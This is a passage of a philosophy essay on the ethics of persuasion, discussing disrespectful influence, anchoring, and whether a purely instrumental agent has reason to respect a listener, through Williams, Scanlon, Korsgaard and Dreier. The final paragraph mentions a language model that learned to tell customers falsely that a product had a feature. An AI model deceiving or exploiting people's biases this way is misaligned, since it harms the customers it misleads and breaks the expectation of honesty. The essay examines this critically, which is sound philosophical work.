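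A persuader can legitimately leave something out because time ran out or because their role is openly one-sided. People expect salespeople to argue for what they sell, so Bob can allow for the omission and look elsewhere for the other side. He can't make that allowance if Suzy introduces herself as an independent energy adviser. Breakey observes that persuaders are more convincing when they seem like honest brokers, which gives a purely instrumental agent a reason to keep its role vague.

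Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* describes a case in which every approach seems disrespectful. People often hold on to political beliefs because their friendships or self-respect depend on them, yet take pride in having reached those beliefs by reasoning. Ignoring the friendships would be insensitive, saying "you only believe this because your friends do" would be uncivil, and quietly working around the friendships would be manipulative. Marshall thinks that persuasion can still be justified, but that the persuader may then owe the other person an apology. Fully informed consent would plausibly remove the disrespect.

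If good arguments can show disrespect, perhaps people can also be influenced respectfully without argument. Dow (2023), in *Aesthetic Austerity in Persuasion*, starts from the principle that people should persuade others only by things that ought to sway them. This principle rules out using the warehouse's bill to sway Bob. It also seems to condemn Martin Luther King's last speech, in which he told his audience that he had seen the promised land, because the beauty of a sentence isn't evidence for what it says. Dow accepts the argument but looks for a more moderate conclusion that leaves room for such speeches.

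Gorin goes further and defends a doctor who uses framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice her considered judgement supports. He calls this manipulation but thinks it isn't wrong. Respect therefore can't be a matter of using facts and avoiding biases. Gorin's defence hardly applies to Suzy, though, because she isn't helping Bob act on his considered judgement.

### Whether the agent has a reason to care

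Suppose the objection is right and Suzy wrongs Bob by using the anchor, though he never notices and she loses nothing by it. Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that she may still have no reason to stop. His *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) proposes that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motivations the person already has, including loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation as well as desires. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin therefore has no reason to drink it, because sound deliberation would not rely on that mistake. Williams also considers a young man who hates everything about military life but whose family insists he has a reason to join the army. Williams held that the family's claim is not true if nothing the man cares about could lead him to join.

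A human Suzy almost certainly has some motive that honest reflection could turn into a reason to be fair. Perhaps she likes Bob, or hates to think of herself as a cheat. A purely instrumental agent may have no such motive. If respecting Bob would serve none of its goals, it has no motive from which it could reason its way to respecting him, and so, on Williams's view, it has no reason to respect him.

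Williams didn't think this made bad behaviour acceptable. He later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and has no motivation that could lead him to treat her better. According to Williams, we can call the man selfish, cruel or brutal, but we can't truthfully say that he has a reason to change. Likewise, it can be wrong for the agent to exploit Bob even if doing so isn't a mistake given the agent's own goals.

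Many philosophers reject Williams's view and hold that Bob's capacity to reason gives everyone a reason not to trick him, whatever they want. If they are right, an agent that doesn't see respect for Bob as a reason would be missing something important, but it wouldn't be irrational in T. M. Scanlon's sense. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon reserved that word for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons.

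Exploiting a listener's cognitive biases could be rational for a purely instrumental agent even if it is wrong.

### Can an agent follow only the instrumental principle?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard tried to close this gap by arguing that the instrumental principle can't bind anyone who accepts no other norms.

A norm must be something that a person can break. Suppose Suzy sets out to win ten new customers this month, which requires telephoning shops every morning, and on Tuesday she stays in bed. The instrumental principle requires her to take the means to her ends. If her end is simply whatever she wants most at the time, she followed the principle on Tuesday, because her end was to stay in bed and she did. The same would be true of anything else she did, so the principle couldn't guide her. She can have broken it only if she still had a reason to pursue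 the ten customers after she stopped wanting them most. Korsgaard concluded that something must make her ends worth holding to, beyond the fact that she wants them.

A purely instrumental agent, as Korsgaard would understand it, accepts no norm about which ends to pursue. If she is right, such an agent isn't fully coherent, because it relies on the principle of taking the means to its ends, and that principle's authority depends on the norms about ends that the agent rejects. Saying that the agent exploits Bob "because that is the rational thing to do" would then explain very little.

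A Humean can reply that Suzy's ends needn't change with every passing mood. If she still wants the customers on Tuesday and believes that she must telephone to get them, staying in bed conflicts with her own attitudes. We can see the conflict without showing that the customers are worth having. She has to telephone or give up the goal, but the requirement doesn't determine which. Consistency works the same way for beliefs. It forbids believing both that the panels will pay for themselves and that they won't, but it doesn't settle which is true.

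Korsgaard could still ask why Suzy should care about being consistent. James Dreier gave a Humean answer in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), arguing that the instrumental principle is special because someone who didn't accept it at all couldn't have a reason to do anything. A Humean can therefore treat this one principle as binding on everyone and deny that respect for other people has the same status. This seems enough to answer the charge that the agent is incoherent, but the Humean has to concede that at least one norm doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

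Even if the reply fails, the argument shows only that Suzy needs some norm about her ends, and "provide for your family" might be enough. Korsgaard needs a further step to show that Suzy must respect Bob. In *The Right to Lie*, she says that a person who makes an exception of herself acts as though her reasons had more force than anyone else's exactly similar reasons, just because they are hers. But her reasons get their force from her capacity for rational choice, which Bob also has. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argued that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing this capacity in everyone.

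The purely instrumental agent can deny ever claiming such force for its goals. Suzy could admit that, from a neutral point of view, Bob's savings matter as much as her commission, and say that she is pursuing the commission because she wants it. Korsgaard would answer that reasons are essentially shared, so Suzy can't act on reasons that count only for her. That premise is at least as controversial as the conclusion it supports, and a Humean will reject it.

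A persuader can be incoherent and still succeed. The language model that learned to tell customers, falsely, that a product had a certain feature did not need to accept the instrumental principle, or any other, to mislead them. If Korsgaard proved her case, Bob could rightly tell such a persuader that it had no claim to be rational, but he would still need another way to protect himself from it.
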